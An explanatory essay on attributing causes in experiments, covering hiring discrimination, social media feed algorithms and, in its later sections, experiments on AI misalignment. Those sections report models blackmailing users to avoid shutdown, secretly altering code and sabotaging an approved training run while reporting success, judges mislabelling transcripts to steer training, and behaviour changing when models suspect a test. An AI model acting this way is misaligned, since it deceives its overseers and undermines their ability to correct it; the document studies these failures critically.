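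The choice of starting point can reverse the conclusion even when no one makes a mistake. In the 2024 draft of the paper, Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists studying which patients doctors send for cancer screening. The first gives Black and white patients identical medical files and finds that doctors slightly favour Black patients. The second has nurses write the files from identical medical histories and finds a slight advantage for white patients, because the nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious terms. The third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds a large advantage for white patients, who more often know their family's medical history. Bohren and colleagues place the Uber study in the same scheme, as one whose starting point excludes differences in preferences.

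A rule that ignores race can pass on a racial gap created elsewhere. An earlier draft by Bohren and colleagues gives the example of *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for internal transfers. Black and white employees with the same schooling had the same chance of a transfer, so a comparison that held schooling fixed would have shown no discrimination. But discrimination in schools had left fewer Black employees with diplomas, and the diploma had no bearing on whether they could do the work.

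Whether a gap at one stage carries over to the next also depends on the rule used at the next stage. Suppose nurses score some Black patients "medium" when they should score them "high". The nurses' bias has no effect on screening if doctors screen everyone who scores medium or above, but these patients go unscreened if doctors screen only those who score high. Adding up the direct discrimination at each stage would miss this, so an iterated audit also has to measure how the result of one stage affects the next.

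### Two rounds of hiring

The first field experiment imitated people applying for an entry-level job and later for another. Bohren and colleagues sent applications to car-industry firms in the United States, which an earlier study had found to have the largest racial gap in callbacks. The procedure had four steps:

1. Send résumés without work experience, under distinctively white or Black names, to measure direct discrimination in the first round.
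2. Send similar résumés with one previous job, to measure direct discrimination in the second round and the value of experience.
3. Estimate how many white and Black applicants would gain experience in the first round.
4. Combine these figures to calculate the total gap in the second round and divide it.

| Callback rate | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% |
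| One previous job | 31% | 27% |

The racial gap in callbacks is 12.4 percentage points for applicants without work experience and 4 points for those with it. A previous job doubles a Black applicant's chance of a callback, but Black applicants have more trouble getting that job. The narrowing is less certain than the gap itself because it is significant only at the 10% level in the main regression of about 1,000 applications.

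Fictitious applicants can't take a job, so the third step needed other data. Bohren and colleagues surveyed 107 hiring managers, who estimated that callbacks lead to an offer 55% of the time for people without experience and 71% of the time for people with it. The researchers also counted local vacancies, and the median was eight.

A rough calculation from these figures shows how the gap builds up. Each application gives an inexperienced white applicant a 0.256 × 0.55 = 14.1% chance of a job, and a Black applicant a 7.3% chance. If everyone applies for eight jobs and the results are independent, 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants will get at least one offer and so gain experience. The chance of an offer from each second-round application is then:

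| | With white applicants' experience | With Black applicants' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Under employers' rule for white names | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| Under employers' rule for Black names | 15.6% | 12.7% |

The total gap is 7 points (19.7 − 12.7). About 3 of those points are systemic if the rule for Black names is the reference, and about 2 if the rule for white names is. Bohren and colleagues calculate a higher systemic share, nearly half of the total for the median number of vacancies. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on the reference and on managers' guesses about their own hiring. Still, a correspondence study of experienced applicants alone would have found only the 4-point gap in callbacks and missed the larger total gap.

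The racial gap in experience also depends on the number of vacancies. On the same assumptions, it would be 7 percentage points in a town with one vacancy, 25 points with eight and 2 points with fifty, where nearly everyone eventually finds a job. Bohren and colleagues conclude that policies against discrimination in entry-level hiring would do most to prevent later gaps in places with a moderate number of jobs. An employer in the eight-vacancy town who interviewed everyone with experience and nobody without it would interview 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, but an ordinary correspondence study would find no discrimination.

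### The language of recommendation letters

The second experiment tested whole recommendation letters because they can differ in many ways, whereas an applicant either has work experience or doesn't. Bohren and colleagues had a language model write the letters from identical résumés under male and female names. The letters for men and women differed in ways that resembled what earlier studies had found in letters written by people. For example, the model wrote that one man "independently spearheaded projects" and that one woman "reliably developed and maintained" software.

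They then recruited 296 hiring managers who had filled science and technology jobs. Each manager rated how likely they were to recommend each of four fictitious candidates for the next stage, and stated an expected wage. The researchers used the ratings to match managers with real applicants, which gave the managers a reason to answer honestly. Some candidates were men with letters written for men, some were women with letters written for women, and some were women with letters written for men in which only the name and pronouns had been changed.

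| Gap, as a percentage of a standard deviation | Hiring likelihood | Expected wage |
|---|---|---|
| Total: men with men's letters, minus women with women's letters | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| Systemic: women with men's letters, minus women with women's letters | 26.6 | 42.7 |
| Direct: the remainder | 2.0 | −11.3 |

The direct effects are not statistically significant, so managers treated men and women with the same letter about equally. The gap came from the letters, which a language model wrote in this experiment. An employer could read applications fairly and still pay women less because somebody else had used such software to write their letters. The effect sizes apply to this model's letters, though, and the design can't show which phrases caused the gap.

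Telling decision-makers about the earlier bias may not help much. The earlier draft by Bohren and colleagues describes a similar test in which hiring managers learned that discrimination had given Black applicants less work experience. The managers still rated these applicants about 20% of a standard deviation lower than white applicants, mainly because of the missing experience. In a laboratory version, the researchers openly biased scores against a randomly chosen group, and participants predicted other people's performance. Participants who saw the biased scores corrected for only part of the bias, even though accuracy earned them money, and those who saw only the first raters' assessments made no significant correction.

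### Switching off the feed on Facebook and Instagram

A feed algorithm, which chooses and orders the posts a social media user sees, is easier to change than an employer. Researchers usually compare it with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023).

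Switching participants to a chronological feed cut their time on the platforms by about a fifth. They spent 37% more time there than the average US user, compared with 73% more for participants who kept the algorithm, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The chronological feed also showed them more political content, more untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

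Other experiments from the same election had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 users in which cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found no detectable effects from removing political adverts for six weeks.

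Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's outside observer, Michael Wagner, who judged the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". Given that influence, Meta may have passed over some experiments, possibly including one that switched an algorithm *on*. Guess and colleagues did not test this because their participants already had an algorithm.

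### Switching the feed on at X

X, formerly Twitter, let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed in 2023, so researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on or off without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 who finished, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

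| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, although the sample is too small to be sure.

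The researchers recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants to see what the algorithm promoted. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Political activists' posts also had a larger share of the algorithmic feed (27.3%, compared with 21.5%), while those of news organisations had a smaller share (11.3%, compared with 26.7%).

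Switching the algorithm off does not necessarily undo these effects, because a chronological feed still depends on whom a person follows. The algorithm shows people posts from accounts they don't follow, and some of them start following those accounts. They still see posts from these accounts if they later return to the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher in the chronological feeds of people they had moved to the algorithm than in those of people who had never moved. People who had used the algorithm for years were presumably already following such accounts, and seven weeks without the algorithm did not reverse that.

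This is a good explanation for the lack of political effects on Facebook and Instagram, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Researchers randomly assigned only the new feed, so the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were older and more educated on average, and used X more for serious news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could lead people both to choose a chronological feed and to react more strongly to losing it. The platforms also differ, and X's algorithm may have promoted political content that Facebook's did not.

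A part of the system may have caused the harm even if a test finds that removing it has no effect. The test shows what would happen if the company removed the part now, which may differ from what would have happened if the company had never installed it.

### Automated viewers on YouTube

People's YouTube viewing records mix the influence of recommendations with that of their own choices. Following recommendations with an automated account doesn't separate the two, because even a biased recommendation may be milder than what the person would have picked. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) compared the two influences directly in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

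They took viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans and selected 125, most of them from heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed recommendations, taking the top video in the sidebar, a random sidebar video or a random one from the homepage. The researchers defined the part due to preference as

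preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

This difference was positive on average, meaning the recommended videos were less partisan. In a regression that accounted for earlier viewing, the baseline difference was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where far-right content begins at 0.16. The difference grew with the number of far-right videos a person had already watched. Centrist viewers saw little difference in either direction.

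A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a viewer's habits change. Accounts that had copied a far-right viewer's watching switched to a centrist viewer's videos, and far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos. A small share remained on the homepage even after 90, and the homepage adjusted more slowly for accounts with a longer far-right history. Past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations less as the viewer watches other things, whereas an account followed on X stays in the feed until the user removes it.

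These results are strong evidence against the claim that YouTube was pushing people who simply accepted its recommendations towards the far right in early 2023. They provide less evidence about how those people came to like far-right videos. The real histories come from people who had been using YouTube with its recommendations switched on, so the preference measured by the formula may already include the recommender's past influence. Automated accounts also have no opinions for recommendations to change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues add that they could not recreate the algorithm YouTube used before its 2019 overhaul, and that their accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

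### Simulated users with hardly any algorithm

If recommendations only moderate what people choose, the problem may come from how people use social networks. To test this, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small platform with 500 simulated users in *Can We Fix Social Media?* Each was a language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, playing a person with an age, income, party and interests drawn from a US election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the simulated users could post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

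Three familiar problems appeared in five runs of the basic version:

- **Echo chambers.** The average score on an index of cross-party ties was −0.84, where −1 means that users follow only their own side. That corresponds to about 92% of follows staying within a group.
- **Concentrated influence.** The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts.
- **Louder partisans.** More partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11) and reposts (0.09).

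The last result is weak. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in followers, and in one run the correlation was only 0.01.

Larooij and Törnberg describe these problems as arising without recommendation algorithms, but half of each basic timeline consisted of popular posts from people the user didn't follow. Their chronological version is a better test because it chose those posts by date instead. It left the echo chambers in place and strengthened the link between partisanship and influence, so neither seems to depend on a popularity ranking. However, it made follower counts more equal. The most-followed user had 56 followers on average, down from 203. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and approaches 1 when one user has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Much of the inequality in the basic version therefore came from the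 algorithm.

None of the other five changes solved all three problems. Showing fewer heavily reposted posts reduced inequality less than the chronological feed did, and showing more posts from the other party had little effect. Favouring posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning weakened the advantage of partisan users and moved the cross-party index from −0.84 to −0.74, but it concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts. Hiding follower and repost counts made users follow and repost a little more, and hiding biographies changed little.

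The main doubt is whether language models behave like the people they simulate. A model trained on a great deal of text about American politics may produce a caricature of a Republican or a Democrat, and the echo chambers would then come from its training data. Hiding biographies is a partial check, because users could no longer see a stranger's stated identity before following them. Echo chambers still formed, but posts can also reveal a person's politics, and each simulated user still had an assigned party. Two other language models, Llama and DeepSeek-R1, produced the same broad patterns, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of GPT-4o-mini, but all three could have learned the same stereotypes. Larooij and Törnberg warn of built-in biases and the difficulty of checking such simulations against real data, and call their findings a starting point.

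In the simulation, a chronological feed helped the most partisan users, but on X the algorithmic feed contained more posts by political activists than the chronological one. The measures differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But a simulated ranking based on reposts is a poor guide to what a particular company's algorithm will promote.

### Changing some users or everyone

One advantage of the simulation over the field experiments is that it changes every user's feed at once. If only one of the 500 simulated users had switched to a chronological feed, the most popular account could have lost at most one follower. Its fall from 203 followers to 56 required everyone to switch. An experiment on a small fraction of a platform's users would have missed nearly all of that drop.

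The same problem affects the experiments on real feeds. Iyer notes that people on the chronological feed in 2020 still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic, so the algorithm may still have influenced them indirectly. Publishers and activists also had no reason to change what they posted when only a few participants' feeds had changed. They probably would if a platform changed everyone's feed for several years. The effects reported over a few weeks or months could therefore underestimate an algorithm's effect on a whole society, or even have the wrong sign.

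The simulation includes these reactions only as far as its designers built them in. For example, its users never get bored and leave, whereas the chronological feed cut the time real people spent on Facebook and Instagram by about a fifth. Larooij and Törnberg's results are more useful for finding effects that a field experiment might miss than for estimating the size of those effects.

The iterated audit is a compromise, because it measures how real employers respond at each stage and then calculates the combined effect. But it assumes those responses would stay the same if the first stage changed for everyone. If all employers stopped discriminating against inexperienced Black applicants, many more people would reach the second round with a previous job, and a previous job might then count for less.

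## Experiments that keep a language model fixed and change its environment

A language model, unlike an employer or a social media user, starts each run with no memory of the last one, so researchers can put the same model through the same simulated situation thousands of times and change one detail.

Researchers have mostly used these experiments to study why models sometimes act against the people they work for. In 2025, Anthropic published tests of models from multiple developers in fictional workplaces. Some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and models also took harmful actions in scenarios about corporate espionage and murder. Models took such actions more often when they were threatened with replacement or when their goals conflicted with the company's.

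Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four newer failures, also in simulations. Models secretly changed code, helped a user hide fraud, gave false labels to other models' behaviour, and coached an employee to disclose confidential information. The false labels are the most useful case for attribution because the task was short enough for the researchers to change a single sentence.

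### A label that depends on its consequences

Lynch and colleagues had models judge another model's conduct. Each judge read one of 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction to help with either experiments meant to distress AI systems or mass surveillance. The judge then had to label whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant".

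In the standard version of the prompt, transcripts with that label would become negative examples in training, so that future models would refuse less. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. In the reversed version, transcripts labelled "compliant" would become the negative examples, and the rate of wrong labels fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8 it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the right answer were the same in both versions, so the stated consequence must have caused most of these errors.

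The stated consequence did not cause all of the wrong labels, since Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label in 27.8% of calls when the prompt stated none. In the cases the researchers inspected, the judges usually found a loophole in the question, for example by treating a refusal as obedience to some higher rule. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors under the standard prompt from 85.6% to 6.7%. The stricter definition also led to no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because the model declined to choose. Declining is acceptable because it gives the operator no false information.

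Confusion is less likely to explain the errors that remained when the prompt explicitly offered the option to decline. Opus 4.8 still chose the wrong label in 16.7% of calls under the standard prompt, while no Claude judge did so in more than 3.3% of calls under the reversed prompt. Models from other companies made far fewer errors in the original test (GPT-5.5's error rate was 11.1%), but this doesn't show that they are more reliable judges, because the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of and did not look as hard for causes that other models might defend.

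### Twelve factors in eleven environments

Changing one sentence in a scenario can reveal a cause of the model's behavior in that scenario, but the same change might have no effect in others. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 factors across 11 simulated environments and 23 models, and collected 628,653 runs. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and they registered their questions and methods in advance.

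Järviniemi and colleagues measured "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions a model takes on its own that violate norms or people's intentions. In one environment, an assistant sorts workplace messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a user asks for an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and the model can fail to send it. They avoid calling such actions misaligned because many have innocent explanations.

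| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions against acting in ways people would not want |
| Whether its goals conflict with people's | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| Whether it faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
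| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether its written reasoning is private | Name of the tag that marks its reasoning |

The strategic factors come from instrumental convergence, the theory that agents with almost any goal have reason to protect themselves and gain resources. A model that behaved this way should misbehave more when misbehaviour would serve its goals and less when it would get caught. The researchers acknowledge that sorting factors into the two columns was a judgement call.

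For each run, a program drew the value of every factor at random and independently of the others. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−[b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)]))

Here *b* sets the starting rate for a particular model in a particular environment, and each *c* is the amount that a factor's value adds to or subtracts from the bracket. The formula looks simpler in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

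odds = P ÷ (1 − P) = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

Changing one factor therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed number, called the odds ratio. If a goal conflict adds 0.405 to the bracket, the odds ratio is exp(0.405) = 1.5, whatever the other factors are. The effect on the probability depends on where it starts:

| Starting rate | Starting odds | Odds × 1.5 | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0152 | 1.5% |
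| 20% | 0.25 | 0.375 | 27.3% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 9 | 13.5 | 93.1% |

When a behaviour is rare, an odds ratio of 1.5 multiplies its rate by about 1.5. Rates can also be converted into an odds ratio. Mythos Preview's errors had odds of 0.856 ÷ 0.144 = 5.9 under the standard prompt and 0.167 ÷ 0.833 = 0.2 under the reversed one, which gives an odds ratio of about 30.

Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios because a rise from 1% to 5% matters more than one from 50% to 54%, though both are increases of 4 percentage points. But no scale removes interactions in every case. In the deadline example, deadlines multiply the old model's odds of harm by 4.1 and the new model's by 8.1. If the ratio were 4.1 for both, the new model's rate of harm under deadlines would be about 11%, not 20%.

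The regression has no term for such combinations of factors, so it can miss them. The researchers checked its fit on a few pairs of models and environments by repeating the same settings 30 times. Even a version with extra factors specific to each environment captured, on average, only about half the variation that the settings could explain. Factors that matter only in combination probably account for some of the rest.

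### How much of the behaviour is strategic

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how well each predicts what the models did. The measure is the log-likelihood, which rises as the regression gives higher probabilities to the outcomes that actually occurred. Let A′ be the improvement from including only the strategic factors, B′ the improvement from only the non-strategic ones, and C′ the improvement from all 12, each compared with a regression that has no factors:

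strategic share = (A′ − B′ + C′) ÷ 2C′

Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and both together by 100. The strategic share is then (60 − 50 + 100) ÷ 200 = 55%. This is again the Shapley rule, which averages what the strategic factors add when they go in first (60) and when they go in last (100 − 50 = 50). The average is 55 out of a total of 100.

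The real share was slightly over half, and for most models it was between 30% and 70%. Six of the 23 models showed too little unsanctioned behaviour for a useful estimate. The share did not clearly rise or fall with the models' capabilities.

The even split may partly reflect the study's design. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, points out that a different choice of factors might have given a different split. Changing how often each condition appeared might also have changed it. A goal conflict appeared in 75% of runs, while the three explicit instructions against unwanted or misaligned actions together appeared in only 15%. A rare condition explains little of the overall variation even if its effect is strong.

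The effects of single factors are easier to interpret. A stated goal and a goal conflict each raised unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of about 1.5. When either clearly affected a model in a given environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, though they varied widely. Threats to the AI had less consistent effects, which is a reason for caution about the 2025 tests, since those centred on the threat of replacement. Explicit instructions not to misbehave, and to consult people, also had large effects.

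Whether the unsanctioned action would work made little difference to how often the models took it. In some runs of the chip purchase scenario, for example, the calendar shows that the user will meet the email's recipient later that day, so withholding the email would achieve nothing. A model pursuing an outcome should then have less reason to withhold it. This is some evidence that the models were responding more to the drama of the situation than to the results of their actions. But the clues were subtle, and the researchers don't know whether the models understood them. Lynch and colleagues greatly changed the behaviour of Claude models by stating the consequence of a label in a plain sentence.

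Some effects also depended on which company made the model. Increasing the amount of irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, and hardly changed it in Google's. These differences are interactions between the model and the environment, so an average over all 23 models would hide them.

### Circular analysis

Rare behaviour is a problem for all of these experiments. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments, so they changed the environments until some appeared. Lynch and colleagues also searched deliberately for failures. Searching this way can make the analysis circular, because researchers may select a situation that produces an effect and then use the same situation as evidence of what caused it.

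Suppose that threatening a model makes no difference on average. Because of accidents of wording, one scenario in ten produces harm in 20% of runs and the others produce none. Adding or removing a threat changes the wording enough to give the scenario a new one-in-ten chance of producing harm at that rate. A researcher tries scenarios containing a threat until one produces harm in 20% of runs, then deletes the threat. The expected rate is now 0.1 × 20% = 2%. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, the threat appears to have multiplied the harm by ten, although any other change to the wording would have had the same result.

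Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision of their environments on random combinations of the factors, so that the environments would not be tuned to the combination they thought most likely to cause trouble. They also chose the models at random, to avoid tuning the environments to one of them. Some bias remains, because the random draws favoured conditions that the researchers expected to be harmful. Revisions that happened to work well under a goal conflict were therefore more likely to be kept. The researchers think this bias is small. They are less confident that the results apply to ordinary use, because even fair comparisons between conditions were made in environments built to bring out bad behaviour.

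The mislabelling experiment began with errors researchers had noticed in earlier transcripts, so part of the drop in mislabelling after the consequence was reversed could be regression to the mean. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the effect was large in several Claude models and reappeared in a longer task where the judge first had to conduct an audit itself. In that task, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all 10 runs with the standard consequence. When the consequence was reversed, none of the three models tested gave the wrong label in 30 runs.

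### Why a strong effect of the environment does not clear the model

A propensity is a pattern of responses to environments. A model that blackmails people only when it faces replacement therefore has a propensity to blackmail people in that situation. This propensity is a flaw in the model, even if removing the threat of replacement stops the blackmail.

To find out what the model contributes, researchers have to keep the environment fixed and change the model. Lynch and colleagues did this with a scenario in which a research agent objects to a training run that its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, in one case by replacing the approved data with zeros and reporting success. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in 1 of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs, so the scenario alone was not enough to cause covert action. The comparison exaggerates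 the differences between models, though, because the researchers had developed the scenario mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

Changing the environment can help identify which propensity a model has. A model that interferes with its own shutdown may have a general tendency to protect itself, or it may be so easy to manipulate that a clever enough scenario could make it do almost anything. To distinguish these explanations, Järviniemi and colleagues suggest varying the threat while measuring the same kind of interference. A self-protecting model has a particular reason to respond to the threat that a merely manipulable model lacks. Similarly, if a new model interferes less, it may care less about its survival, or it may only be more reluctant to disturb procedures that people have set up. These two kinds of model would behave differently when a threat to their existence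 doesn't look like a shutdown.

Goal conflict had an especially large effect on the Claude 4.5 models in the chip purchase scenario, where they almost never failed to send the email unless there was a conflict. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the models had often stopped to ask the user for clarification. That is a reasonable response to a tense situation, even if it delays an urgent email, so the large effect is not enough to show that the models were serving their own goals.

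UK AISI concludes in its summary that the results support reading earlier incidents as partly "indicative of genuine misalignment". The paper, however, describes the study as giving no direct evidence about deeper questions of this kind. The more cautious reading seems right, because the experiment establishes that goal conflict changes behaviour, but the chip purchase scenario shows that a change in the predicted direction can have a harmless cause.

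### Criticism of misalignment experiments

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming (the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that studies of scheming risk the same mistakes. The criticism also came from UK AISI, and Järviniemi and colleagues designed their study partly in response.

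Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that many experiments lack controls for simpler explanations, such as role-play or ambiguous instructions, which later turned out to account for much of one well-known case of shutdown resistance. They also criticise the use of language models as judges. When they rescored the same responses from earlier experiments with different judges and thresholds, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. In a deception test with a reported 97.1% agreement with human raters, they found that 18% of the scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive.

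High rates of misbehaviour can also result from the scenario. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* that most of the models they tested misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. Their program rewrote each dilemma until the conflict was sharp enough, and half of the available actions were harmful by design, so these rates can't indicate how often an agent would misbehave at work. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues study how behaviour *changes* between conditions instead of how common it is, and *SchemeArena* (2026) also varies its conditions separately.

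Defenders of the original experiments reply that some of those experiments were never meant to explain anything. A red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, can use one convincing transcript, without a control group, to refute the claim that a model never blackmails anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues accept this as long as the aim is only to demonstrate a failure. Gupta and colleagues likewise ask for evidence that fits each study's claim rather than one standard for all studies. On this view, the 2025 tests are good evidence that models could blackmail people, weaker evidence about why they did, and hardly any evidence about how often they would do so in ordinary use.

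Judges remain a weak point in the newer studies. Järviniemi and colleagues gave their judge a description of one concrete act, such as suppressing a particular message, which leaves less room for interpretation than a general question about misalignment. They also revised the instructions until the judge's verdicts rarely differed from their own. The mislabelling experiment raises a separate worry that a judge with a stake in the result may misreport it even when the question is clear.

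### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can change the model's behaviour and hide a propensity. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's blackmail rate in the original 2025 scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. The earlier rate of zero therefore depended partly on the model recognising the test.

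Awareness can also distort a comparison between two conditions. A goal conflict may affect behaviour directly, but it may also make a scenario look artificial, and a model that suspects this may behave differently. The odds ratio combines both effects. Järviniemi and colleagues found that several factors changed how often the Claude 4.5 models voiced suspicion. A goal conflict at most doubled the odds of suspicion being voiced, which was less than the researchers had expected given how openly the scenarios discussed the conflict. Whether people would review the model's actions, and whether those actions would work, had effects of similar size.

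It is hard to predict whether a model that suspects a test will behave better or worse. It may behave well to pass, or treat the scenario as fiction and play the villain. In the training-run scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. Suspicion therefore made little visible difference, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a substantial effect. This comparison also misses any suspicion the model didn't voice.

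### Teams that share one goal

For an agent that works in a team, the other agents are part of the environment. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies, one managing and eight writing code, for each of five Claude models. The single agent and the team each had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

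The instructions set the goals of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, that costs (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient. The share of cases caught therefore measures how far a program favors safety over cost.

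The share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams of Mythos Preview agents than for a single agent. The difference was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Testing a single agent, or a team on another task, would have predicted these results poorly.

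Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. They used a language model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then added these three behaviours to a regression one by one, to see how much of the single agent's advantage would remain:

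| Behaviours included in the regression | Single agent's advantage in cases caught |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and noticing harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

The three behaviours together account for 84% of the gap. This is an indirect effect, as measured in causal path analysis, and it has the same weakness, because in runs where agents test their work, they may also be more careful in other ways. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased it towards finding neglect in the bad runs, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation. Most of the reduction comes from the last step, which is so close to the outcome that many causes would act through it. For example, an agent may leave a fault alone because it expects a colleague to fix it,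 or because its instructions cover only one part of the program.

Changes to the team's organisation are better evidence, because the researchers assigned them. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program helped in most cases. The most reliable change combined this with a written safety specification from the manager. On the sepsis task, this combination brought every model's team into the range of single agents, including those reminded about safety, so the improvement did not come only from mentioning safety.

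The explanation fits the second task less well. In that task, the same three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only in Opus 4.7, although the lead and the specification together still helped. The explanation also places part of the cause in the model, because developers train agents to stay within their instructions. That habit is usually desirable, but in a team it leaves some work that no agent does.

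### Agents that serve different people

People increasingly send their own agents to compete for a shared resource, where there is no common goal or manager. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams with one agent for each user to a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. They used 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models from three companies. Three of the settings give scores for the outcome of the whole group, here for teams whose agents could send one another messages:

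| Setting and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: value of changes included, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Full clinic: urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

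In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip for which one user had made a particular request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

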